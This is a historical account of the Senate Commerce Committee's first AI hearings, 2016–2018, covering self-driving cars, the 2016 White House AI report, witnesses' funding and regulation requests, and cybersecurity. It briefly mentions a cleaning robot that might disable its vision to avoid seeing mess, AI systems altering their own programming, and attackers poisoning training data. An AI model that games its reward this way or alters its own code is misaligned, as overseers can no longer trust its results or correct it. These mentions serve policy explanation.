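# The Senate Commerce Committee's first hearings on artificial intelligence under John Thune, 2016–2018

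## The committee, its chairman and AI policy before November 2016

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation held its first two hearings on artificial intelligence in November 2016 and December 2017. They were among the first that Congress devoted to the subject. John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, chaired the full committee from 2015 until early 2019, but subcommittee chairmen led both hearings. Ted Cruz of Texas led the first and Roger Wicker of Mississippi led the second. Thune himself led hearings on cybersecurity and self-driving cars, where AI was one part of a broader topic.

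The hearings are still of some interest because they show what senators thought of AI well before most of their voters had an opinion about it, and because Thune became Senate majority leader in January 2025. On one reading of the record, the committee's members treated AI mainly as a source of growth and national strength, and asked first what government should fund or stop obstructing. This attitude can be called "innovation-first framing", though the phrase is not Thune's. How far Thune was responsible for it depends partly on what a committee chairman controls.

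### What the committee oversees and who runs its hearings

Senate rules refer bills on 19 subjects to the Senate Commerce Committee. Thune listed them in the *Legislative Activities Report of the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2017). They include communications, highway safety, civil aviation, consumer products, civilian space science, sports and the Panama Canal. AI is not among them, but it fell to the committee under broader subjects such as research policy, transportation, and "standards and measurement". The last is the field of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, many of them voluntary.

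In 2015 and 2016 the committee had 13 Republican and 11 Democratic members. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat and former astronaut, was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The committee and its six subcommittees held 80 public hearings in those two years.

A hearing gathers information and puts it on the public record, but it does not change the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), senators may hold one before anyone has introduced a bill, and they do not have to draft a bill afterwards or base one on the testimony. A hearing is a fairly weak sign that the committee considers a subject worth its time, since the committee held 80 hearings in two years.

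Whoever chairs a hearing has broad latitude in organizing it, but the full committee had a few controls that its subcommittees lacked. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2015), Thune could subpoena a witness if Nelson approved or did not object within 72 hours. If Nelson objected, the members could still authorize the subpoena by a vote. Both men had to approve any hearing held away from Capitol Hill and any broadcast of a hearing. The rule on subcommittees provided only that any committee member could sit with any subcommittee at its hearings and that the subcommittees would be formed anew when the chairman changed. The rules did not require Cruz or Wicker to clear a topic or a witness list with Thune.

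The subcommittee chairmen were therefore primarily responsible for choosing AI as a subject. Thune led the committee, could have attended the hearings, and was content to count them as the committee's work. The Senate Commerce Committee's *114th Congress Final Report* (2017), which opens with a message from Thune, includes AI in a passage headed "Encouraging Innovation", among the emerging technologies on which the committee had held hearings and demonstrations, alongside drones, self-driving vehicles and augmented reality. The passage adds that helping entrepreneurs does not always require legislation, and that oversight and talks with "job creators" restrain "the federal bureaucracy's inclination to overregulate". This is good evidence of the committee's position under Thune, but weaker evidence of his own views on AI, because the passage covers five technologies and is not separately signed.

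### What "AI" meant in 2016

Legislators who heard "AI" in 2016 would have thought of search engines, voice assistants such as Siri, programs that read medical images, and self-driving cars. OpenAI released ChatGPT six years after the first hearing, and nobody in the Senate in 2016 was debating software that could hold a conversation or write an essay. Most of the recent progress came from machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of following rules written by hand. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, gives the example of a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. The company collects past log-ins, labels each one as fraudulent or not, and has the software work out a rule for classifying new ones.

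The best AI system's error rate on a well-known image recognition test fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of about 5 percent. In one study of lymph node images, cancer-detection software had an error rate of 7.5 percent and a pathologist 3.5 percent, but combining the two reduced the rate to 0.5 percent. The Council called systems built for specific tasks like these "narrow AI" and distinguished them from "general AI", a notional future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

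### The self-driving car hearing of March 2016

Eight months before Cruz's hearing, the full committee considered one use of AI, self-driving cars, at a hearing Thune convened on 15 March 2016 called "Hands Off: The Future of Self-Driving Cars". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Self-Driving Cars Exhibit Outside Senate Dirksen Building* invited the public to see the vehicles on the street beforehand. Thune spent part of the morning in the passenger seat of a Chrysler 300c that the parts maker Continental had modified to drive itself.

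According to Roll Call's *Senators Let the Cars Do the Driving*, the car Thune rode in had to leave the District of Columbia, where local law barred fully autonomous driving, and sit through traffic on Interstate 395 before it could drive itself in suburban Virginia. Thune called this a good example of the "patchwork" of state rules and suggested that Congress and federal agencies should work together on it. He was impressed by the car, which edged away from a passing dump truck, and described saving lives as "the real goal in all this". He said, "I don't want to see the feds come down with a heavy hand," but he did want a framework with "general rules of the road".

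In *Thune Examines How Self-Driving Vehicles Could Benefit Consumers and Businesses* (2016), a release from his Senate office, John Thune described to his constituents a family from Sioux Falls riding more than 350 miles to Mount Rushmore without touching the wheel, and a business owner from Aberdeen doing paperwork on the way to a delivery in Watertown. He said Congress must ensure that the framework for developing the technology "encourages growth and innovation and is not stifled by regulatory red tape". According to the release, he had made keeping the United States at the front of the "technological revolution" a priority for the committee, but the text does not mention AI by name.

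In *Hands Off* (2016), the official notice of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee asked witnesses to discuss their work on automated vehicles, their plans for winning over consumers, and what they thought government should do to promote innovation, "including removing unnecessary hurdles". The wording suggested that some hurdles were unnecessary, though witnesses could disagree. Four of the five witnesses worked for companies with a stake in the answer: Chris Urmson of Google, Mike Ableson of General Motors, Glen DeVos of the supplier Delphi and Joseph Okpaku of the ride-hailing company Lyft. The fifth was Missy Cummings, who directed a robotics laboratory at Duke University.

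The most specific request came from Urmson (2016), in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*. He began with safety, saying that traffic accidents had killed more than 38,000 Americans in 2015 and that human error caused 94 percent of accidents. Google's cars had driven over 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode, with 17 minor crashes in seven years of testing. He then argued that partly automated cars were dangerous because people stop paying attention when a car mostly drives itself. In one government-sponsored study, they took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take back control. Google had therefore designed a car that needed no human driver, and it wanted to leave out the steering wheel and pedals.

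State and federal rules both stood in the way of fully self-driving cars. Legislators in 23 states had introduced 53 bills on self-driving cars in two years, and the five states that had passed laws had no common definitions or licensing structures. California had just drafted regulations that excluded fully self-driving cars. The federal vehicle standards had been written for cars with human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which enforces those standards, had agreed in February that software could count as the "driver", but the standards still required manual turn signal and headlamp controls and a rear-view mirror. Urmson argued that some of the manual controls could make a fully self-driving car less safe because a passenger might interfere.

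So Urmson asked Congress to give the Secretary of Transportation new authority to approve, through a "prompt and transparent process", safety technologies that met or exceeded the level of safety that existing standards required. This was a narrower request than deregulation, because the required level of safety would stay the same and companies could meet it with designs that the old standards did not foresee. It is difficult to show that a new kind of car is as safe as the old kind, and Urmson did not specify in his testimony what proof would be enough.

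Cummings thought the proof was a long way off. *Hearing Examines Future Vehicle Technologies*, an account of the session in the trade magazine AutoInc., reports that she granted the research had already produced useful features such as crash avoidance. She called going from those to a car that could drive safely in all conditions "a huge leap that companies are not ready to make". The cars struggled with heavy rain and snow and could not follow a traffic officer's gestures. An attacker could feed them false satellite positions, and a $60 laser device could make them see objects that were not there. She also wanted to know who would have access to the pictures and location data the cars sent back.

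Nelson pressed the same worry. He too wanted American companies to be able to build these vehicles, but he reminded his colleagues that defects in single components, Takata airbags and General Motors ignition switches, had grown into national safety crises. He asked what would happen if hackers exploited one flaw in thousands or millions of cars at once. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, raised privacy and liability and also opposed a patchwork of state regulations. The parties and the companies largely agreed on that last point. Okpaku told the senators that regulations were necessary and that restraint and consistency mattered just as much.

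Outside the hearing, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected to the kind of change Google wanted. It argued that the cars still needed a steering wheel and a brake pedal, citing Google's own reports that test drivers had been compelled to take over 341 times. The figure is not conclusive, since Google had put those drivers in the cars to monitor a prototype, but it shows why an approval process would need a standard of evidence that outsiders could check.

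In September the Transportation Department issued a first federal response, its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. According to the National Science and Technology Council's summary, the policy gave manufacturers a 15-point safety assessment and offered states a model policy to reduce differences between states. It also explained how regulators could use their existing powers, including limited exemptions for testing unusual designs, and discussed new authorities they might seek. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on the Release of Federal Automated Vehicles Guidelines*, Thune called the guidance "an important step" and said regulators would have to oversee the technology "without hampering innovation". He expected "new needs for oversight" and Congress's own role to become clearer with time. This was a fairly warm welcome for a Democratic administration's guidance from a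 chairman who had warned of red tape in March. He turned to legislation only in 2017, with a self-driving car bill.

### The White House report of October 2016

On 12 October, three weeks after the car guidelines, the Obama administration published the report whose account of machine learning appears above. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, wrote it after officials held five public workshops and collected 161 written comments that summer. The report made 23 recommendations. The administration also published a companion plan for federally funded AI research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

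The National Science and Technology Council advised officials to start with existing regulations. It said that when AI enters a regulated product such as a car or an aircraft, they should weigh the risks it removes and those it adds, then ask whether these regulations cover the new risks or need adapting. If a regulatory response would raise costs or slow useful inventions, they should look for ways to ease it without harming safety or fair competition. The commenters had broadly agreed that general regulation of AI research or practice would be "inadvisable at this time". The Council also told agencies to bring in senior technical experts, reasoning that good regulation requires understanding the technology.

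Much of this amounts to light-touch regulation, meaning few binding rules and a preference for voluntary standards and existing law. It came from a Democratic White House a month before the 2016 election. A Republican committee that took the same approach was therefore in keeping with the advice of the day, and the innovation-first framing cannot be attributed to Thune or his party alone.

The Council wrote that developers should not deploy a system unless they could reach "justified confidence" that it was safe and controllable. To show how difficult this could be, it used an example from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and five colleagues. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might learn to switch off its vision. The Council called for heavy testing and for developing AI safety engineering into a mature field, drawing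 on aviation and other industries with long experience of managing risk. It also recommended that agencies using AI for consequential decisions about individuals take extra care to verify that the systems worked and were fair, citing evidence that a commercial tool used by some judges produced racially biased risk scores.

The Council discussed superintelligent machines only briefly. It thought long-term fears about them "should have little impact on current policy", because the sensible near-term steps were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Those steps were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and to fund research on the later ones. The Council also asked officials to monitor progress towards general AI, at home and abroad, and industry to keep the government informed of milestones it expected to reach soon.

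The Senate Commerce Committee used the White House report to introduce its own first AI hearing in *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). It said that Cruz would convene his Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness on 30 November for a broad overview of AI, including "policy implications and effects on commerce". The committee described the report as an outline of opportunities, with advice on using AI for social good and better government, and noted the 23 recommendations and the research plan. The announcement omits the advice on regulation and safety and does not name Thune.

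## The hearing of 30 November 2016, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"

Cruz's subcommittee met on the afternoon of 30 November, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Four people testified. Eric Horvitz ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, and Andrew Moore was dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Greg Brockman was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a non-profit research company less than a year old. Steve Chien supervised an AI group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

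The committee had announced a fifth witness, Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, but noted that the list might change. A release from the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, still named him among the five people Cruz had invited. He almost certainly did not testify. The Computing Research Association's same-day account, *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, lists only the other four as appearing. Reporters for Route Fifty (2016) also counted four.

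### Cruz's opening statement

Cruz said the Industrial Revolution, Henry Ford's assembly line, aviation and the internet had all disrupted people's lives and had also been "engines for commerce". He described AI as the next of these and perhaps the greatest. Some observers, he said, thought the internet might be best remembered for making AI possible. He cited self-driving cars, voice assistants and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion, as signs that AI had already gone "from mere concept to reality".

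He then cited a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035 and raise labor productivity by up to 40 percent, and one by the market research firm Forrester that investment in AI would grow by more than 300 percent in 2017. These forecasts are weaker evidence than they sound, because Forrester was predicting what companies would spend on AI rather than what they would gain from it, and Accenture sells advice on adopting new technology. Moore and Brockman also cited Accenture's growth forecast in their written testimony, so all three men were relying on the same estimate.

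Cruz said that the United States was the "preeminent leader" in AI but that this could soon change. He quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the biggest buzz in China's internet industry was about competing with American companies in AI. He said that ceding the lead to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and might harm its national security, though he gave no evidence about Russia.

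Cruz's statement gave jobs and privacy about a sentence each. He said that workplaces would find "new opportunities thanks to productivity enhancements" and that Congress would need to consider what AI meant for privacy. He did not mention layoffs or regulation, and he asked only that Congress begin to learn about the technology. The statement therefore matches only half of the innovation-first framing. Cruz valued AI for growth and national strength, but he named nothing that government should fund or stop obstructing, while the witnesses made many such suggestions.

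### What the witnesses asked for

Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with uses that were already practical. The Postal Service had used software to read handwritten addresses since the 1990s, and its machines now sorted more than 25 billion letters a year. Hospitals could train software on records of past cases to identify the patients most likely to be readmitted, then give them extra help. About a fifth of the Medicare patients hospitalized in 2004 were readmitted within 30 days, and readmissions cost an estimated $17.4 billion that year.

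He also listed many hazards. A system that worked in the laboratory might encounter situations its designers had never modeled. An attacker could plant false examples in its training data. Software that advised judges on bail could repeat and amplify the biases in old court records. Someone could build a system that changed people's beliefs without their noticing.

Horvitz wanted public money for AI research and for studies of its social effects by specialists in law, psychology, economics and ethics. He asked governments to open their data to researchers where privacy and security allowed, and to pay for technical education and retraining. He proposed that government, industry and civil society write ethical guidelines together, which might later become formal industry standards. He said these should not "impede innovation and progress", and that privacy rules should not limit innovation.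 His position was close to light-touch regulation, though he took the risks more seriously than that label might suggest.

Moore's main concern was the supply of people with AI skills. In *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2016), he estimated that a computer science graduate with expert training in AI added between $5 million and $10 million to a company's bottom line. Companies were bidding high for these graduates, and the professors who trained them were leaving for industry. Moore suggested more fellowships for graduate students and "star grants", multiyear awards to keep the top 100 researchers in universities. He wanted the country to keep attracting foreign students and researchers, and he asked for new kinds of training for workers who would use AI without a computer science degree. The university's report of his remarks, Spice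 (2016), *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors*, adds that he said the country should be preparing a million high school students to join the industry.

Moore agreed with the White House that AI needed a "science of safety, dependability, and trust". The usual methods for checking that software behaves correctly do not fully work on software that keeps learning, so he asked for investment in new methods and in places to test them. He also wanted federal "grand challenges" on subjects such as education and the rural economy, in which teams would compete to solve a set problem.

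Moore was more direct about regulation than Horvitz or Brockman. He wrote that AI would "demand new regulatory paradigms" and that without progress on them, American inventions would probably take root abroad. He had in mind rules that would help products reach the market while serving health and safety, much as Urmson had in March.

One of Moore's examples seems to have received fewer questions than it deserved. Carnegie Mellon researchers were using AI to infer people's appearance, background and surroundings from recordings of their voices, and had helped the Coast Guard investigate hoax distress calls. Moore presented this work as a return on 20 years of federal funding. He named privacy as a challenge elsewhere in his testimony, but not when discussing this example.

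In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman put basic research first, asking the government to maintain or increase its funding for basic AI research. He cited Jason Furman, chair of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, for evidence that the best level of spending on basic research was two to four times the actual level. That estimate covered basic research in general, so it does not show that AI in particular deserved more. At the hearing, according to Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016), Brockman compared roughly $1 billion from the government with $8 billion from the technology industry.

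Brockman thought companies should compete on products but share basic research, because openness sped up discoveries and drew the best scientists to the United States. He wrote that industry laboratories were "publishing everything they discover", which was too generous. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) pointed out that Apple had published no papers and that no paper explained how IBM's Watson or Microsoft's Cortana worked.

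Brockman's most distinctive request was for public contests and measurement. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for self-driving cars over 150 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant covered only seven. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a course that imitated city streets. ImageNet, an image recognition contest that began in 2010, also spurred progress. A neural network, a machine learning program loosely inspired by the brain, won it in 2012 and set off the boom that the senators were discussing. Brockman wanted new contests for systems that act in the world, because a fixed set of test images cannot show how a robot's actions change its surroundings. He also asked the government to monitor the whole field and forecast its progress, so that officials could tell real advances from hype.

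Brockman wrote that the internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought, and that AI developers should build in safety, security and ethics as early as possible. He asked officials to meet with companies regularly and tell them what the government needed to know, so that OpenAI and its peers could monitor the right things in their own work. This would have made the government better informed without requiring any company to report anything.

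Chien explained why some AI research needed public money. Engadget reports that an AI-controlled NASA spacecraft had been observing the Earth for a dozen years, and that the Mars rovers relied on AI to navigate. The Register quotes Chien as saying that exploring the "nooks and crannies of the Solar System" would require more AI, but that there was "no clear financial motive" for anyone to pay for it. This is a better argument for public funding than the size of the AI market, because companies already had good reason to develop products that would sell.

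All four witnesses wanted the government to spend more on AI research, according to The Register. Their agreement is not surprising, because Moore's and Chien's institutions depended on federal research money, and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI hired people trained with that money.

### Thune's question about the "talent war"

Neither Thune nor Nelson appears on the subcommittee's list of members in Senate Commerce Committee, *Space, Science, and Competitiveness*. Both came anyway, as the committee's rules allowed. According to CRA, Thune asked Moore how the United States could win the "talent war" and keep its leadership. Moore answered that this began in middle school, by encouraging more students to learn mathematics and science. (Route Fifty has him recommending an earlier start, in elementary school.)

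The phrase "talent war" came from Moore's testimony. Thune asked how the United States could stay ahead in AI, taking for granted that it should, which fits the innovation-first framing. But his question is weak evidence of what he thought, because CRA summarized it in half a sentence and may have left out other things he said. His decision to attend is perhaps as informative, since it shows some interest in a hearing he did not have to organize or sit through.

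The remedy Moore proposed in his reply was also his slowest, since a 12-year-old in 2016 would have finished college in about 2026. The grants and fellowships in his written testimony could have helped sooner, but they would have needed federal money right away.

### Skynet and nearer dangers

Cruz asked the panel how worried people should be about AI, then rephrased the question: "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" Skynet is the AI system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. CRA reports that he also asked whether Elon Musk was right to fear that AI researchers might be "summoning the demon". One of the witnesses worked for OpenAI, which Musk co-chaired with Sam Altman at the time.

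The witnesses agreed that AI posed no imminent threat. Moore compared the systems of the time to "idiot savants", which were very good at searching the possibilities people prescribed for them but could do nothing else. Horvitz said the technology was not close to making anything like Skynet possible. Brockman thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away".

Moore's comparison described the AI of 2016 fairly, but it could not show what later systems would do. Horvitz dealt with that question better. He argued that imagining bad outcomes as fully as possible would help to thwart them, and that "the things we do today are really important". According to Route Fifty, one question he thought worth answering early was how to stop systems from changing their own programming. In his written testimony he had treated this as a subject for research, along with methods for proving limits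 on what a system can do. Brockman similarly thought that work on questions researchers could already answer would help with the harder ones later.

Other dangers were more immediate. Horvitz told the senators that the law was "unsettled" on whether the programmer, the user or the software itself was to blame when an intelligent machine made a mistake. He warned against cultural biases in "high-stakes applications", and CRA reports that he thought users would not trust a system that could not explain its recommendations.

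Moore drew a different lesson from misuse. The Hill's *Overnight Tech* quoted him as saying that AI was "available to bad guys too" and that repressive regimes could now use face recognition. "We need to stay ahead," he concluded. That might help the United States defend itself, but would not stop a repressive government from using face recognition on its own citizens.

### Displaced workers and algorithmic transparency

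Nelson raised the question of job losses, which Cruz had passed over. As Riley reported in *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs*, Nelson cited Musk's prediction that robots might take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living, and asked, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" Truck driving, with about 1.7 million American jobs, was the obvious example. Peters, the subcommittee's ranking member, also wanted to make sure that American workers were "not left behind".

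Horvitz answered that the country urgently needed to train and retrain its workforce. Moore found it interesting that everyone was so concerned about a lack of jobs when there was such a shortage of people trained in AI. But most people who lose jobs to automation can't fill vacancies for AI experts, and Nelson seems to have seen this. He said the country had just been through an election in which lost jobs were a big topic, and that maybe truck drivers "don't want to be trained to work on a computer". Nobody had a good reply, and Futurism's *The Dawn of AI*, published the following week, was right that the hearing produced few concrete solutions.

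No privacy or consumer group was on the panel, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, sent a written statement. In *Congress to Examine Artificial Intelligence* (2016), EPIC said the committee should support "Algorithmic Transparency", meaning that people should be able to find out how an automated system reaches decisions that affect them. EPIC considered this essential to making AI accountable. It was then in court over the government's "risk assessments" of travelers, and it also listed a case about secret source code in DNA forensics.

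Horvitz came fairly close to this position. He wrote that transparency "may be especially important in applications in governance", and he wanted research that could lead to best practices. EPIC, however, wanted transparency as public policy. A best practice does not give a traveler flagged by a secret program the right to an explanation.

### Whether it was Congress's first AI hearing

"This is the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence," Cruz said in his opening statement. His office made the safer claim that it was the first "focused solely" on AI. The Joint Economic Committee, of which Cruz was a member, had held a hearing on a closely related subject on 25 May 2016, published as *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016). Thune had held his own hearing on self-driving cars two months before that.

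Those hearings show that Congress had already begun to discuss how AI might affect jobs and roads. Neither was about AI as a whole, so they do not contradict the claim by Cruz's office. But the office offered no evidence that it had checked the decades before 2016, when AI was already an established field of research, so one can say with confidence only that the hearing was "among the first."

### The hearing of May 2025

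On 8 May 2025 Cruz, by then chairman of the full committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". OpenAI and Microsoft sent witnesses again, this time Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centers.

Several requests had hardly changed since 2016. In Lima-Strong (2025), *Transcript*, Smith asked for federal support for basic research and for investment in education, as Horvitz had. Altman wanted the most skilled researchers to be able to come and work for American companies, as Moore had. China was still the main rival. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked about Skynet, which had also come up in 2016.

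The largest new request was for physical infrastructure. The companies wanted more electricity, faster permits, more data centers and chip factories, and more electricians. In 2016 Horvitz had discussed the power grid as something AI could help run. The companies also wanted export rules that would let them sell American AI widely abroad.

OpenAI's testimony on regulation also changed. Brockman had asked the government to measure AI's progress and keep in touch with the laboratories, and had not discussed whether companies should need permission to release a product. Cruz now asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Asked whether NIST should set standards for AI, Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes. Lima-Strong notes that Altman had openly embraced calls for regulation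 at a Senate hearing only two years earlier, so OpenAI had not moved steadily away from its 2016 position. Altman also did not reject all rules, and when asked by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, he said self-regulation was not enough.

Cruz had changed more than the witnesses had. He had cited the internet in 2016 as an example of a technology that created wealth, but in 2025 he used it to argue for light-touch regulation. He promised a bill for a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies try out products under relaxed rules, and warned that "standards" was often a code word for regulations. At the same hearing, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, described a bill that she and Thune had written to set basic guardrails for the riskiest uses of AI outside defense. Altman told her that regulating according to risk made "a lot of sense".

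## What Thune said in 2017 about AI, cybersecurity and self-driving cars

On 23 January 2017, three days after Trump's inauguration, Thune set out his general view of technology policy at State of the Net, an internet policy conference. His office published his prepared remarks as *Thune Outlines Commerce Committee Tech Agenda for 115th Congress* (2017). He said that his committee did not guide new technologies and that "technology guides us to the policies that are needed". In his view, innovators and entrepreneurs would decide the digital future, and the best that government could do was help them succeed while "making sure we are not accidentally standing in their way".

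In his prepared text, Thune argued for putting innovation first but never mentioned AI. He used the phrase "light-touch" once, about internet regulation. He accused the Federal Communications Commission of pursuing an "aggressively activist and partisan agenda", citing a report in which the agency questioned phone plans that let customers stream some video and music without using up their data.

Thune wanted rules even for the internet, but he objected at least as much to who made them as to how many there were. He asked Congress to pass a bipartisan law protecting the open internet, with "clear and reasonable rules for the digital road", because regulations that shifted with each administration left companies uncertain.

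The closest Thune came to discussing AI was on self-driving vehicles, which he said would be one of the committee's most significant areas of oversight. More than 30,000 people had died on American roads every year since 1946, and he thought the technology could eventually give roads a safety record comparable to that of commercial airlines. He said connected cars could warn one another, check traffic and download software updates, in reply to people who wanted to keep the cars off the internet to protect them from hackers.

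### The cybersecurity hearing of March 2017

Thune next took up AI by name at a full committee hearing on 22 March. In its notice, *The Promises and Perils of Emerging Technologies for Cybersecurity* (2017), the Senate Commerce Committee promised a discussion of new vulnerabilities as well as new defenses. The notice was more even-handed than the one for Thune's 2016 self-driving hearing, which had mentioned "unnecessary hurdles". The agenda also included quantum computing, blockchain (a shared ledger that is very hard to alter) and the "internet of things" (everyday devices with an internet connection).

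The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Promises and Perils of Emerging Technologies for Cybersecurity* (2018), a printed hearing transcript, records Thune saying more about AI than he did at any of the other early hearings. He began by saying he had made emerging technologies a priority and that "we've held some of the first hearings in Congress" on AI, self-driving vehicles, the internet of things and augmented reality. The claim is fair for the list as a whole, but the committee had held just one hearing on AI itself, and Cruz pointed out later that morning that his subcommittee had held it.

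Thune said AI would "increasingly allow computers to mimic cognitive functions associated with humans". The investor Venky Ganesan, one of the witnesses, defined AI in almost the same words in his written testimony. The definition is loose, since it covers both a chess program with handwritten rules and software that learns from data, but it was adequate for an opening statement.

He then warned that hackers could use AI to "identify cyber vulnerabilities and victims faster" and that future quantum computers could break current encryption "with ease". Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve some problems that ordinary computers can't. In December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said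 these weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

Thune proposed research, partnerships between government and business on managing risk, and a larger cybersecurity workforce. He pointed to two laws he had helped write. The American Innovation and Competitiveness Act directed NIST to work with outside experts on encryption that future computers could not break. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 supported research, security standards and a scholarship program that included Dakota State University, in his home state. His office's release on the hearing, *Staying Ahead of New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), repeats these proposals and mentions a planned bill to help small businesses use NIST's security guidance, but omits his warning about hackers using AI.

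Thune gave his first turn at questions to Wicker, who asked about training workers. Near the end, Thune asked his own questions, mostly about blockchain. He also told Ganesan that people often confused AI with automation, and asked how many security start-ups were really using AI and how far they had to go. It was a good question for an investor, because companies had an obvious reason to call their products AI. Ganesan replied that there had been a lot of progress on narrow problems, such as sorting security alerts, but he did not estimate how many start-ups were really using AI.

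### Attackers, defenders and China

Steve Grobman, chief technology officer of Intel's security business, gave the clearest account of how attackers could use AI. Criminals trying to trick people into opening harmful messages had always had to choose between sending many crude ones and writing a few convincing ones. Software could now use people's social media posts to write convincing messages automatically, so criminals could send them in large numbers. Attackers could also train software on the results of past break-ins to rank the most promising new victims. Grobman said attackers were already starting to choose victims this way.

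Ganesan was less worried. He wrote that criminals had little reason to pay for expensive AI research because old tricks, such as getting someone to click on a bad link, worked so well. That argument was reasonable in 2017, but it depended on AI remaining expensive. He also thought a machine that could hack any system was far off, and wrote that no credible expert expected general AI before 2045.

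The main attraction of AI for defenders was speed. Caleb Barlow of IBM said that an average security center saw 200,000 events a day, far more than its staff could examine. IBM sold Watson software that read security reports and suggested which events mattered. In the company's own tests, it was 60 times faster than manual analysis, though early on it had misidentified "ransomware" as the name of a city. Malcolm Harkins of the security company Cylance said the software his company sold could recognize malicious programs in milliseconds, before they ran, including kinds that nobody had seen before.

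Grobman explained why such results might not last. Hackers study each new defense and look for a way around it, he said, whereas water does not change how it evaporates when forecasters get better at predicting hurricanes. Hackers might corrupt the data a defensive system learns from, or set off so many false alarms that its owners make it less sensitive. Cruz, who had heard a similar warning in November, asked about an attacker who quietly alters the data behind an AI system's decisions. Harkins suggested blockchain records for critical data and stricter checks on users' identities. Barlow thought the answer was more AI, which could notice odd events that people would miss.

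The fifth witness, Eric Rosenbach, had been chief of staff at the Pentagon. He testified that China was investing heavily in AI, supercomputing and blockchain, and that some corporate leaders expected it to lead the world in AI hardware within several years. China had also built AI into the "Great Firewall", which controls what its citizens can see online. He thought Russia was probably a decade behind the United States and China in emerging technologies and would concentrate on disrupting other countries' technology. Barlow wrote in a later answer that the United States led in creating new AI technologies but that China was moving quickly, helped by government money and widespread consumer use. He asked for public data sets, research funding and more graduates, much as the November witnesses had.

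### The NIST framework and Thune's written questions

After the hearing, Thune sent every witness written questions for the record, which the Senate Commerce Committee printed with the answers. In one, he presented NIST's Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity as a model. NIST had published it in 2014 for power companies, banks, hospitals and other organizations whose failure would cause widespread harm. It sorts security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A company using it lists its most important systems and data, compares how well it performs each function with how well it should, and works on the largest gaps first.

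The framework lets companies choose their own tools, and NIST cannot punish anyone who ignores it. Grobman thought this explained much of its success. NIST had developed it in a year, at public workshops around the country. Regulators who attended had to agree not to attribute what they heard, so companies could be frank about their weaknesses. He and Ganesan also argued that detailed rules would go out of date because threats change faster than regulations, and that companies would spend money proving compliance instead of dealing with the latest danger.

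Nobody knew how many companies used the framework. Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat, accepted that technology would change faster than detailed rules could, but said that without figures on adoption senators were "working in the dark". Harkins agreed that the figures would be useful, but warned that having a framework was like having a calculator and did not prove that anyone was doing the sums correctly. Schatz replied that people without a calculator were certainly not doing them correctly.

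Thune's question about cybersecurity was a leading one. He noted that the private sector and security experts had praised the framework's flexibility, then asked whether cybersecurity policy, "especially in the context of the emerging fields we discussed", should "maintain a flexible, voluntary approach, and avoid mandatory compliance measures". A witness who disagreed had to reject both the premise and the committee's own legislation. The question is fair evidence that Thune preferred voluntary standards for securing AI systems, but it covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't show his views on other issues, such as biased software in the courts.

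Ganesan answered, "Yes, I absolutely believe" it should, because the field was too dynamic and the adversaries too "fleet-footed" for fixed requirements. But he supported mandatory compliance in some cases. He told Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that companies selling internet-connected devices to the government should have to take part in the NIST framework, support their products with security updates and carry insurance. He told Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, that vendors of critical infrastructure should also have to follow the framework and be insured.

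Grobman also said yes. Barlow went further, writing that compliance measures on emerging technologies, whether for security or privacy, would "stifle the growth of the digital future". Harkins wanted flexibility but did not rule out mandates. He thought the government should find out why existing mandates had failed before adding any, and he suspected that some required companies to use 20-year-old technology.

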